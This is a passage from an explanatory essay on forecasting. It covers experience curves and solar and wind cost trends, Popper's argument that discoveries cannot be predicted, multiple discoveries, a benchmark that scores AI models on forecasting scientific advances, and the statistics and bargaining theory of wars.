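which is Moore's law with μ = αr. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, give figures for solar modules over 41 years. Cumulative production grew at a rate of 0.318 a year and α was 0.38. Multiplying them gives 0.121, the same as the yearly rate at which prices actually fell. A 23% fall with each doubling and an 11% fall each year describe the same history, because production doubled about every 2.2 years.

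Uneven growth in production could make the two laws' predictions differ, but cumulative production smooths out most of the unevenness because one year's output is only part of the running total. Lafond and colleagues derive an approximation which implies that if production grows by about 10% a year and that rate typically varies by 10 percentage points, the growth rate of cumulative production varies by only about 2 points.

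### Forecasting the past

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six proposed laws using data on 62 technologies. It used hindcasts, which test a forecasting method on past years using only the data available before those years. Wright's law did best, though a later paper describes Moore's law as roughly tied with it.

That later paper, *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), examines how wrong such forecasts usually are. Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy, household goods and food, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. For every year possible, they averaged the five most recent yearly changes in cost and projected that average forward. This gave 8,212 possible forecasts, of which they mainly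 used the 6,391 that extended no more than 20 years ahead.

Farmer and Lafond treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks have lasting effects. If a shortage pushes the price 20% above its old trend line, the forecaster applies the usual rate of decline from the new price rather than expecting a return to the old line. They found this more accurate on average than fitting a fixed trend line, especially over short periods.

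If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error τ years ahead, from m past changes, is

σ² · (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the size of a typical yearly shock, estimated from the same m changes. The term τ comes from future shocks, which accumulate as independent errors do in any sum. The term τ²/m arises because the forecaster has only estimated the drift, and an error in the yearly rate grows with every year ahead. The fraction in front allows for the uncertainty in σ.

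A solar forecast with a drift of −10% a year, yearly shocks of 0.15 on the logarithmic scale and 33 past changes gives a median price ten years ahead of e^(−1), or about 37% of today's. The expected squared error is 0.0225 × 1.067 × 13.03, or about 0.31, and its square root is 0.56. Since e^0.56 is about 1.75, the range of one standard deviation runs from 37% divided by 1.75 to 37% multiplied by 1.75, or from 21% to 64% of today's price.

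The hindcast errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Shocks tended to carry over, so an unusually large price fall one year made another more likely the next. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by adding 63% of each year's shock to the following year's change. They chose 63% because it matched the errors, so the match in overall size is only weak evidence for the model. The fit of that one number at all horizons from 1 to 20 years is stronger evidence. But when they estimated the carry-over directly from each technology's record, the average was only about 25%, which suggests that the model is missing something.

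For the solar example, the formulas give these results:

| Years ahead | Median price, compared with today's | One-standard-deviation factor, independent shocks | The same, with carry-over | Chance that the price is above today's, with carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 26% |
| 5 | 61% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 10 | 37% | 1.7 | 2.1 | 9% |
| 20 | 14% | 2.4 | 3.3 | 5% |

The exact price of solar modules is harder to forecast further ahead, but we can be more confident that it will have fallen. Solar modules have about a one in four chance of costing more next year than they do now, but only about a one in twenty chance of costing more in 20 years. This is because the average yearly decline adds up, while the random ups and downs partly cancel out.

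Farmer and Lafond made a forecast of this kind from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt. Their method gives a median of about $0.25 for 2025, in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from about $0.05 to $1.20. The solar industry's roadmap put the price at the end of 2025 at $0.09, or roughly $0.07 in 2013 dollars. The two price series are not identical, but the outcome appears to be inside the range. A planner who used only the median would have expected modules to cost more than three times as much as they did.

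Some technologies are much easier to forecast than others. Transistor costs fell by about 39% a year, with typical shocks of 0.24, while the cost of American milk fell by 2% a year, with typical shocks of 0.02. In general, the faster a technology improved, the less steady its progress. Forecasts were also more accurate when they used more past data, which would not have happened if the rates of improvement had changed quickly.

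### Does making more of something make it cheaper?

Lafond and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Wright's law, using 51 of the technologies. The errors from Wright's law were only slightly smaller than those from Moore's law, and usually in the same direction. The test also favored Wright's law because the researchers used the actual figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to predict before forecasting the cost in a particular year.

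Even a perfect fit would not show that production lowers costs, because falling costs can also increase production by lowering prices and attracting more buyers. Lafond and colleagues cite research on fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially, which counts against Wright's law. But a study of American production in the Second World War, when demand for weapons rose for reasons unrelated to their price, indicates that higher demand did reduce costs. A simple time trend, however, predicted wartime costs about as well.

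### How random trials produce a steady curve

Neither law explains why costs fall so regularly. The economist John Muth offered one explanation in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986), where he modelled improvement as a random search through a fixed set of possibilities. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009), McNerney, Farmer and colleagues extended his model to technologies with many interacting parts.

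In the simplest version, a product has one component, whose cost is a number between 0 and 1. Each trial draws a new cost at random from that range, and the manufacturer adopts it only if it is lower than the current one. If the current cost is c, a trial succeeds with probability c, and a success cuts the cost in half on average. As the cost falls, successes therefore become rarer. After t trials, the expected cost is

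1/(1 + t)

so doubling the number of trials roughly halves the cost. If the number of trials is proportional to cumulative production, this is Wright's law with α = 1.

The average curve is smooth, but a single component improves in jumps. The first thousand trials bring about seven improvements. The second thousand have a 50% chance of bringing none, because the best of 2,000 random draws is equally likely to be in either half.

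The cost of a product with many components falls much more steadily than the cost of a single component. Suppose a product has 100 independent components, and each has already been through a thousand trials. During the next thousand trials for each, about 50 components will improve, give or take five. The cost of a single component typically differs from its expected value by about 100%, but the total cost of all 100 differs by only about 10%. The same square-root rule makes a country's deaths steadier than a village's. An engineer can expect the product to become cheaper without knowing which components will improve or how.

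Parts of a real product also affect one another. A lighter engine may need a different mounting, for example. In the model of McNerney and colleagues, changing one component means redrawing the costs of a whole group, and the manufacturer accepts the change only if the group's total cost falls. If the group's current total is 0.1, a random redraw succeeds one time in 10 for a single component, one time in 200 for a group of two and one time in 6,000 for a group of three. Costs therefore fall more slowly in designs with larger groups. After many trials, the cost is proportional to

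t^(−1/(γd\*))

where γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to find cheaper versions of each component. The design complexity, d\*, is the size of the group that holds the product back. If every change affects three components and γ is 1, the exponent is 1/3 and each doubling of trials cuts the cost by 21%, close to the 20% that studies of real products often report.

The number of components doesn't affect this long-run rate, so a product with a thousand components can improve as fast as one with ten if each change affects the same small number of components in both.

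The model does not show whether Wright's or Moore's law is correct, because nobody can count the trials in a real industry. Cumulative production is one proxy for the number of trials, but research spending or time might be a better one. In *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, Basnet and Magee (2016) derive exponential improvement over time directly from a model in which inventors combine existing ideas into new ones, which others can combine in turn. They too expect slower progress where components interact more, and they report improvement rates from 3% to 65% a year in different fields.

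### When one part holds back the rest

McNerney and colleagues also explain why some technologies improve steadily and others in jumps. A component can improve whenever someone changes it or another component that affects it. It is most likely to improve through whichever of these changes involves the fewest components. The slowest component to improve is the one for which this minimum number is highest, and d\* is that number.

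They simulated three designs 50,000 times each, with seven components per design. In the first, four components tied for slowest to improve, each with a group size of two. These four came to make up most of the cost, but they improved at different times, so the total fell fairly steadily. In the second, one component had a group size of four and the next slowest had two. The slowest component gradually came to dominate the cost. It rarely improved, but when it did, the total sometimes dropped sharply, so the cost fell in irregular steps.

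If a product has 100 equally expensive parts, halving the cost of one makes the product 0.5% cheaper. If one part makes up 90% of the cost, halving its cost makes the product 45% cheaper. A forecaster can extend the first product's cost trend with some confidence. The second product's cost depends on when someone solves one problem, so the forecaster has to predict an event.

Jumps are also common in technical records, which depend on the best products rather than an average. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) find that 77.8% of the episodes of substantial advance they studied in electronic components lasted a single year.

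The model simplifies how engineers work. Real engineers learn from earlier attempts instead of searching blindly, and they redesign products so that fewer parts depend on one another, whereas the model keeps those connections fixed. McNerney and colleagues propose testing the model by comparing the design complexity of real products with how fast their costs fell, but γ is hard to measure separately. The model supports the claim that random improvements can add up to a smooth curve, but it is weaker evidence that they do so in any particular industry.

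### Coal, nuclear power and the choice of sample

Some costs have not fallen. According to Farmer and Lafond, the inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, and in 2015 it was roughly what it had been in 1890. Fuel made up about 40% of the cost of electricity from coal, which limited how cheap that electricity could become. Doubling the efficiency of power plants would only halve the fuel cost, while the cost of solar modules halved about every seven years.

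The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States doubled or tripled over the period studied. The search model cannot produce this rise because manufacturers in the model reject every change that increases costs. In reality, regulators may require a safer design even if it is more expensive. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, note that nuclear costs have increased with experience worldwide, although there is evidence that South Korea reduced them. They distinguish mass-produced equipment, where an improvement in one factory can spread around the world, from construction and installation, which depend more on local workers, suppliers and rules. A nuclear plant requires a great deal of construction and installation.

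Coal and nuclear power show why the choice of sample matters. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol and corn, because these showed no significant improvement. They judged this from each technology's full record, which someone forecasting at the time would not have had. Their hindcasts therefore show how well the method works for technologies that turned out to improve. A forecaster who picks a promising technology today faces the extra risk that it will not improve. Even the original 66 may have been unusually successful, since most of the data came from earlier studies of falling costs.

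When Farmer and Lafond removed half of the 53 technologies at random, their results hardly changed. This shows that the findings did not depend on a few unusual cases, but the test cannot correct for technologies missing from the original data.

### Can a forecast make itself come true?

Companies that plan around a trend may help keep it going. Nagy points out that many corporate strategies, industry roadmaps and government policies depend on forecasts of technological progress. Chip manufacturers and their suppliers published joint roadmaps from the early 1990s until 2016, setting out what each generation of chips would require and when. A supplier whose equipment was ready two years early might have had no customers for it, and one that was two years late might have lost sales to a competitor. Each company therefore had a reason to aim for the roadmap's date, and to spend more on research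 if it was falling behind.

If chipmakers coordinated their work around a roadmap based on Moore's law, the trend was steady partly because of that coordination, and it might have been less regular if nobody had forecast it. It is hard to say how large the effect was, because there is no second chip industry without a roadmap to compare it with.

Roadmaps are unlikely to explain falling costs in general. The price of milk also fell steadily, and dairy farmers were very unlikely to have been trying to meet a published target. Forecasts alone cannot make a technology cheap either. For several decades, forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three, but costs did not fall to meet them.

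### Solar and wind

In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) forecast the costs of solar and wind power by splitting each cost into its parts. Since 1990, the cost of solar modules has fallen by about 12% a year, and so has the cost of everything else needed to build a solar farm, including installation and permits. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen in almost three decades of data.

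Solar costs kept falling while the industry changed greatly. By 2005, before Chinese modules entered the world market in large numbers, solar electricity was already about 1,000 times cheaper than in 1957, and it has since become another ten times cheaper. Baumgärtner and Farmer attribute a fivefold reduction to China, out of a 10,000-fold total. Wright's and Moore's laws both measure progress in ratios, so the two reductions should be compared on a logarithmic scale, where China's share is about 17%. Baumgärtner and Farmer understate that share as 0.05% because they divide five by 10,000.

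Baumgärtner and Farmer use Moore's law to estimate that, if the trends continue, solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, in 2020 dollars and not counting storage. At recent rates of growth, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow down before then. Production would then take longer to double, so under Wright's law the cost would fall more slowly, to between $12 and $15 in 2050. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast.

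For wind, they expect a cost of $43 in 2050 and an eventual floor of about $35. As turbines become cheaper, the costs that are not falling make up a growing share of the total, much like the slowest component in the model of McNerney and colleagues. Extending the past trend in the total cost of wind power would therefore overestimate the fall.

Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that wind turbines became cheaper largely by becoming bigger, which also made them harder to install, while solar panels stayed about the same size. By their figures, wind power would still cost about $35 per megawatt-hour even if turbines were free, so going below that floor would take cheaper installation, cheaper finance or windier sites. They checked the floor by leaving out the most recent data and forecasting it from the rest, and the results agreed with what had happened. But there is only one global record of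 wind costs to test, and installation costs may not stay flat.

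## Why can particular inventions not be foretold?

A forecaster in 1990 could have extended the trend in solar prices without knowing which improvements would keep it going. Karl Popper argued that no forecaster could have known them, because nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. From this he drew the much broader conclusion that nobody can predict the course of history.

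### Popper's argument

Popper published the argument in 1957, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. By historicism he meant the view that social scientists can find laws of history and use them to foretell its next stages, as he thought Karl Marx had tried to do. The rest of the book criticised this as a poor method. In the preface, quoted in naimisha_forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he said he had now refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". The core of the argument has three steps:

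1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* reproduces two further steps in Popper's argument, that there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics and that historicism therefore fails.

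Few people would dispute the first premise after antibiotics and nuclear weapons. To support the second, Popper imagined a predictor, either a scientist or a calculating machine, trying to predict its own future results. To state exactly what it will conclude next year, it would have to reach that conclusion now, so the result would no longer be in the future. He applied the same reasoning to societies of predictors who share their results.

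Without that extension the argument would fail, because a group that has already made a discovery can foresee another group making it. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy quotes the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when the Cold War ended. Diaconis then learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on similar problems. A well-read mathematician in Moscow could have predicted some of what Americans would later discover.

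### Predicting the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1972), in *The Sources of Unpredictability in Human Affairs*, argued that nobody can predict social life in the way physicists predict the physical world. In *After Virtue* (1981), he illustrated Popper's point with a story about two people in the Old Stone Age. One predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, and then realises that he has just invented the wheel by describing it, so nobody else can invent it later.

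The story is about having an idea for the first time. People may build the invention much later, and a forecaster can predict that without paradox. In 1945 the writer Arthur C. Clarke described relay satellites that would stay above one point on the Earth, and the first one reached that orbit in 1964. Having an idea is also different from knowing that it is true. Mathematicians could state Fermat's last theorem for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. Someone in 1900 who predicted a proof would have known what it would establish, but not how the argument would work.

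MacIntyre's speaker could also have said that somebody would soon find an easier way to move heavy loads. That describes what the invention will do but not how it works. The chemist William Crookes made a forecast like this in 1898, when he warned the British Association that the world would run short of wheat within a few decades unless chemists learned to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air. He expected them to succeed, and they did. But he thought they would use electric arcs, perhaps powered by Niagara Falls. In 1909 Fritz Haber demonstrated the process that later became dominant, which combines nitrogen with hydrogen at high pressure over a catalyst.

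Popper's argument therefore rules out predicting the content of a new idea, but it may still be possible to predict that somebody will solve a problem, roughly when, or what the solution will do.

Popper's conclusion about history is also too broad. It holds for whatever depends on the content of future discoveries, but some quantities depend mainly on how many improvements people make, and others, such as the number of 60-year-olds in 2050, hardly depend on new knowledge at all. Popper accepted that his argument left room for some social predictions, such as an economist's claim that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. Marx's defenders can use that concession. Mises Wire mentions their reply that Marx described tendencies and never made unconditional forecasts, in which case Popper's argument would not apply to him.

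### Discoveries made more than once

Several people sometimes make the same discovery at about the same time, which would be odd if discoveries were wholly unpredictable. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray, according to (Roughly) Daily (2025). Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 such cases, which sociologists call multiples.

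In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further. He argued, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", and that the discoveries needing special explanation are those only one person made. One of his examples was the chemist Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished. Other people later made the same discoveries without knowing of his work.

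Peter Turchin, who looks for mathematical regularities in history, disputes Popper's claim that discoveries are unpredictable. Biologists ignored Gregor Mendel's account of heredity in 1865, but three others rediscovered it in 1900 and published within two months of one another. Turchin concludes that a discovery needs a society ready to accept it as well as a brilliant individual, and that Popper's claim is "overstated, if not simply wrong".

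The rediscovery shows that genetics did not depend on Mendel, but not that anyone in 1899 who hadn't read his neglected paper could have said what the three were about to publish. If two people had invented the wheel in the same week, neither could have described it the week before. Ogburn and Thomas thought both that an invention was inevitable once its preconditions were in place and that nobody could know it in advance.

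Multiples are better evidence about timing, since they suggest that a discovery comes soon after it becomes possible. But some discoveries take much longer. The historian Joan Bromberg, cited in (Roughly) Daily, notes that the ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them.

### Apples and blindfolded pickers

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price thought that chance could explain the multiples. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he imagined a tree with 1,000 apples and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach up at random. Some apples will have several hands on them although nothing draws people to those apples in particular. The number of hands on an apple roughly follows the same Poisson formula as the deaths by horse kick, with an average of one hand per apple. Price compared the result with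 Merton's collection, which comes to 261 cases:

| Independent discoverers | Merton's cases | Expected among 1,000 possible discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unknown | 368 |
| 1 | Not counted | 368 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 8 | 0.6 |

Hundreds of multiples can therefore occur even when 37% of the available discoveries are not made. In that case, a forecaster could predict that about 632 of the 1,000 discoveries would be made, give or take about 15, but not which ones.

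The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested the idea further in papers summarised in his *Select Publication Abstracts*. In 1978 he found that the Poisson formula accounted for almost all the variation in Merton's list and in that of Ogburn and Thomas. He concluded that scientific advance is largely indeterminate, and that luck matters too much for either social determinism or the "great genius" theory to be right. A year later he compared chance, genius and the spirit of the age as explanations, using 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance was the best explanation, followed by the spirit of the age.

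The formula fits less well for discoveries with many claimants. If it held exactly, multiplying the number of cases with k discoverers by k and dividing by the number with k − 1 would give the same average for every k. Merton's cases give 0.9 for k = 3, 1.3 for k = 4 and 1.8 for k = 5. The numbers of cases are small, and historians may have been generous about what counts as the same discovery. But eight cases have six or more discoverers, which is far too many for a formula that predicts fewer than one.

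Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same excess in a much larger collection of over 40 million journal articles. They counted papers as multiples if each independently displaced the same earlier paper in later citations. This measure is indirect, because such papers may have had a similar effect without containing the same discovery. The number of discoverers had a long tail that the Poisson model does not produce. Li, Lin and Wu take their results as support for Merton's view that historical context matters more than individual genius.

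If some discoveries are easier to spot than others, one would expect a long tail. A problem that would receive an average of three independent solutions has only a 5% chance of going unsolved, while one that would receive an average of 0.1 has a 90% chance. Lists of famous multiple discoveries come mostly from the first group, so they make discovery in general look more inevitable than it is.

### Would someone else have found it?

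Clancy estimates how often scientists duplicate one another's work. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, but their answers imply that the risk of this on any one project was only about 2.5%. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein structure in a shared database, more than one team had independently worked out the structure of 2.9% of the proteins. The rate of duplication among American patents was about 0.02%.

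If the chance that somebody else makes a discovery is 2 to 3% a year, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody else will have made it after 20 years. Clancy suggests that the annual chance might be 10% for a discovery that scientists can already see is important, which would leave a 12% chance that nobody else makes it in that time. These figures assume a constant annual chance, and nobody knows whether a neglected idea becomes easier or harder to find. The number of people searching also varies widely. The protein cluster that attracted the most submissions had almost 50 times as many as the median cluster.

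A discovery with a 10% chance of being made each year has an even chance of arriving within about seven years, while at 2.5% it takes about 27. Nobody could name the year with much confidence in either case, but a forecaster who sees many capable teams working on a problem has good reason to expect a solution sooner. The hardest discoveries to foresee are those whose importance nobody recognises until afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

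Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, also argued that whether a discovery is inevitable depends on how many people are searching for it. Historians know who succeeded but rarely how many others tried and failed, so he could not say how many scientists it takes to make a solution likely. He warned that if governments funded only one team per problem to avoid "wasteful duplication", the discovery might no longer be inevitable, at least for a time.

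### Famous misses

On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told the British Association that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". *The Times* reported the speech the next day. Rutherford was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms, and he was right that these used far more energy than they released.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read the report in London and, by his own later account, was annoyed by it. While crossing a street soon afterwards, he realised that an element which released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one could sustain a chain reaction. He and Rutherford had the same published physics to work from in September 1933. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing which element would work, so his idea left a detail unspecified, as Hayek's theories do. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann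 found the evidence that uranium atoms split in December 1938, and the first reactor ran in Chicago four years later.

Other forecasters were too pessimistic about inventions that were almost finished. On 9 October 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew ten weeks later.

Forecasters have also predicted inventions too early. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a United Nations conference in Geneva that within two decades scientists would find a way to control the release of fusion energy. Seventy years later, no fusion plant supplied electricity to a grid. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. Simon and Newell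 were right about what the machine would do but wrong about the date by about 30 years.

H. G. Wells nearly predicted the date of one discovery but got details of its use wrong. In his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, a scientist first makes elements artificially radioactive in 1933, and Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie did so in early 1934. But the novel's atomic bombs, unlike real ones, keep exploding for weeks. People remember Wells's date because it was nearly right and Rutherford's remark because it was wrong, so we can't judge from either how accurate such forecasts usually are.

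### Testing AI models on new discoveries

A fairer test needs a large set of forecasts chosen by a fixed rule. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called CUSP. It covers 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, taken mainly from *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and lists of prominent AI papers. The researchers turned these advances into 17,429 questions and put them to six AI models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much older GPT-4o. None of the six was among the strongest models by late 2026. The main results concern advances that became public after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ended.

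| Question | Range of scores | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Will this advance happen by a given date? | 45–53% correct | 50% by guessing, 57% by always answering no |
| Which of four approaches will work? | 43–79% correct | 25% by guessing |
| Propose a method that would solve the problem | 3.3–5.0 out of 10 | None |
| In which month will the advance become public? | 0.18–0.50 out of 1 | 0.30 for an error of one year |

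The models did best when they had to choose between approaches, where GPT-5.4 scored 79%. In MacIntyre's terms, the question had already described the wheel, and the models only had to pick it out from three wrong alternatives. When the models had to propose a method themselves, GPT-5.4 still did best but scored only 5.0. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models' proposals were plausible but seldom matched what scientists did. They base this on a low "alignment" score, but they define alignment as whether a proposal addresses the stated problem, so the evidence for a mismatch is weaker than it sounds.

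One set of questions was about drugs that might strengthen the pain relief of morphine and fentanyl without worsening their effects on breathing. GPT-5.4 predicted that researchers would not show this by December 2025, but they did. It answered yes to an altered version of the claim that turned out to be false. It also chose the wrong approach from four options, and predicted November 2029 for a result that came out in December 2025.

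GPT-5.4 answered about 50% of yes-or-no questions correctly for advances from before its cutoff, which its training data could have covered, and 49% for later ones. The scores therefore don't prove that discoveries are unpredictable. Some of the difficulty must come from the questions, which often depend on very fine details, or from how the models answer them.

All six models predicted dates that were too late, by a median of four to 26 months depending on the model. Even a perfect forecaster would have made some of this error because of how the researchers chose the events. Suppose 1,000 advances are equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, and a forecaster sensibly guesses five years for each. About 100 will arrive in the first year, and anyone who checks only those will find that every guess was at least four years too late. Llama 3.3, the weakest model at choosing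 between approaches, scored best on dates, perhaps because it tended to guess early.

The models were better at dating advances in AI, with an average score of 0.48, than in medicine (0.29) or chemistry (0.20). Some of the AI questions are threshold questions about when a benchmark score will reach a given level, so a forecaster can extend the series of past scores. Even these forecasts can be wrong. The best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI systems operate a computer, was 79.6% in April 2026, when the models were asked to predict when it would reach 83%. It reached that level the next month, earlier than any of them had predicted.

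Wu and colleagues also gave people and GPT-4o the same background material on 100 advances in AI. The people got 73% of the yes-or-no questions and 67% of the multiple-choice questions right, while GPT-4o got 52.5% and 40%. The people took the test after many of the advances had happened. The researchers told them to skip any they recognised, but someone could still have answered correctly because of a half-remembered headline. If the people were really forecasting, then some particular advances are foreseeable once somebody has described them.

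## Why are wars and political upheavals hard to foresee?

Wars resemble discoveries in that their number over a long period is more regular than their dates. Richardson (1944), in *The Distribution of Wars in Time*, counted the wars that began in each year from 1500 to 1931, using a list by the political scientist Quincy Wright. It gave 299 outbreaks, or 0.69 a year. The last column shows what a Poisson process with that rate would give:

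| Wars beginning in the year | Years observed | Years expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 223 | 216.2 |
| 1 | 142 | 149.7 |
| 2 | 48 | 51.8 |
| 3 | 15 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.1 |
| 5 or more | 0 | 0.3 |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. A forecaster who knew only the rate could have predicted that wars would begin in about half of all years.

The fit fails over longer periods. When Richardson divided the 432 years into eight blocks of 54, the number of outbreaks ranged from 16 in 1716–1769 to 54 in 1824–1877. By Lexis's test, the blocks have a Q of 1.9, which would be very unlikely at a constant rate. By the formula for shared swings, the rate seems to have typically varied by about a quarter from one block to another. Variation of that size would raise Q for single years only from 1 to 1.02, too little to notice even in four centuries of data. Richardson compared this to the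 way fat and lean become hard to notice when meat is minced.

Someone in 1716 who used the average since 1500 to forecast the next 54 years would have expected about 36 wars, more than twice as many as broke out. Yet Richardson found no steady trend towards more or fewer wars, with 143 outbreaks in the first half of the period he studied and 156 in the second.

### How large wars get

Richardson also proposed that the sizes of wars follow a power law. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested both ideas on the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between their start dates were consistent with a Poisson process. The sizes of the 51 wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths fitted a power law with an exponent of 1.53. This exponent is for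 the probability of a given size, so the tail exponent ζ, for the probability of exceeding a size, is one lower, at 0.53.

With an exponent that low, a war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times rarer, so the largest wars account for most of the deaths. A tail exponent below 1 also implies an infinite average death toll. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research, points out that the real average must be finite, because no war can kill more people than there are. But it is still extremely hard to estimate. A forecaster can therefore predict roughly how many wars will occur in the next 50 years far more confidently than how many people they will kill.

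### Has war declined?

Many scholars believe that war became less common or less deadly after 1945. Clauset defines a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the deadliest quarter of wars. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

To see whether luck could explain the lull, Clauset kept the starting dates of all 95 wars and repeatedly gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical record. About 62% of these simulated histories contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. He calculated that if large wars continued to arrive only once every 12.8 years, it would take about 100 years after 2003 to distinguish the post-war peace from a lucky run. Even with no large wars, it would take only a few decades less.

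The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2011 that a person's risk of violent death had fallen greatly over the centuries. This could be true even if the number of wars stayed constant, because the world's population has grown. Clauset objects that anyone who divides war deaths by world population is assuming that more people in Canada would mean more violence in a war in Yemen. The objection matters for claims about what causes wars, but deaths per person are still the right measure of an individual's risk.

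Statisticians also disagree about whether the timing or size of wars has changed. According to *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb found no change in either in data going back to 60 CE. Pinker and the economist Michael Spagat replied that nobody could rule out a change without comparing the periods just before and after the Second World War. In *Statistical sightings of better angels* (2020), Nygård, Hjort and Cunen analyzed wars of all sizes, not only the largest, and found a change, most likely in 1950. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the change might instead have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

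Two dozen large wars are too few to show whether such wars have become rarer. If they started independently and at a constant rate, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing five or fewer in the last 64 years. That is weak evidence of a decline, especially because people chose the dividing date after seeing the data. But the same figures also fit a rate that halved. Clauset concedes that his results can rule out only a dramatic change.

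The dispute hardly matters for some forecasts. The chance of at least one new large war in 20 years is about 93% at the average rate since 1823, and still 79% at the slower post-war rate. Russia's invasion of Ukraine started such a war in 2022.

### Bargaining and hidden information

Steady rates do not explain why particular wars are hard to predict. The political scientist James Fearon offered an explanation that starts by asking why governments fight at all. Fighting damages both sides, so both would do better to agree beforehand to the outcome the war would have produced.

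Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, imagines two sides dividing $100. Either can choose to fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each side, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30. In general, if A wins with probability p and the sides' costs are c_A and c_B, as shares of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between

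p − c_A and p + c_B

Suppose A builds a stronger army and everyone can see that its chance of winning has risen to 80%. The range of acceptable shares for A rises to between $60 and $100, but it does not disappear. A forecaster who knows about the army can predict a better deal for A, but has no reason to predict a war.

The range can disappear if the sides disagree about who would win. If both are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of the $100 gives both that much. They could correct the mistake by sharing what they know about their forces and their willingness to fight. But each has a reason to exaggerate to get a better deal, so neither can trust what the other says.

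In *Testing War in the Error Term*, Coletta and Gartzke (2003) work through a case in which two sides, A and B, are dividing $100 and only B knows what a war would cost it. If A knows only that B's cost is somewhere between $0 and $50, with every value equally likely, A does best to demand $65. B accepts the remaining $35 if war would cost it more than $15 and otherwise fights, so the chance of war is 30%. A could avoid any risk of war by demanding $50, but demanding $65 brings it $54.50 on average.

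An observer who knows everything except B's cost can predict that about 30 of 100 such crises will end in war, but not which 30. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that the sides take account of whatever they both know when they bargain, so something they did not know must tip a crisis into war. He compares this to share prices, which already reflect what traders know and so move in response to surprises. Researchers may become good at predicting crises, but he expects them to do little better than chance at predicting which ones become wars.

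Gartzke originally put the chance of war in his example at 50%, a mistake that he and Coletta corrected in 2003. The correction weakens his conclusion. If war cost A $40 instead of $20, A's best demand would fall to $55 and the chance of war to 10%. Observers who can estimate such costs can therefore tell riskier crises from safer ones, although Coletta and Gartzke warn that the costs are hard to measure.

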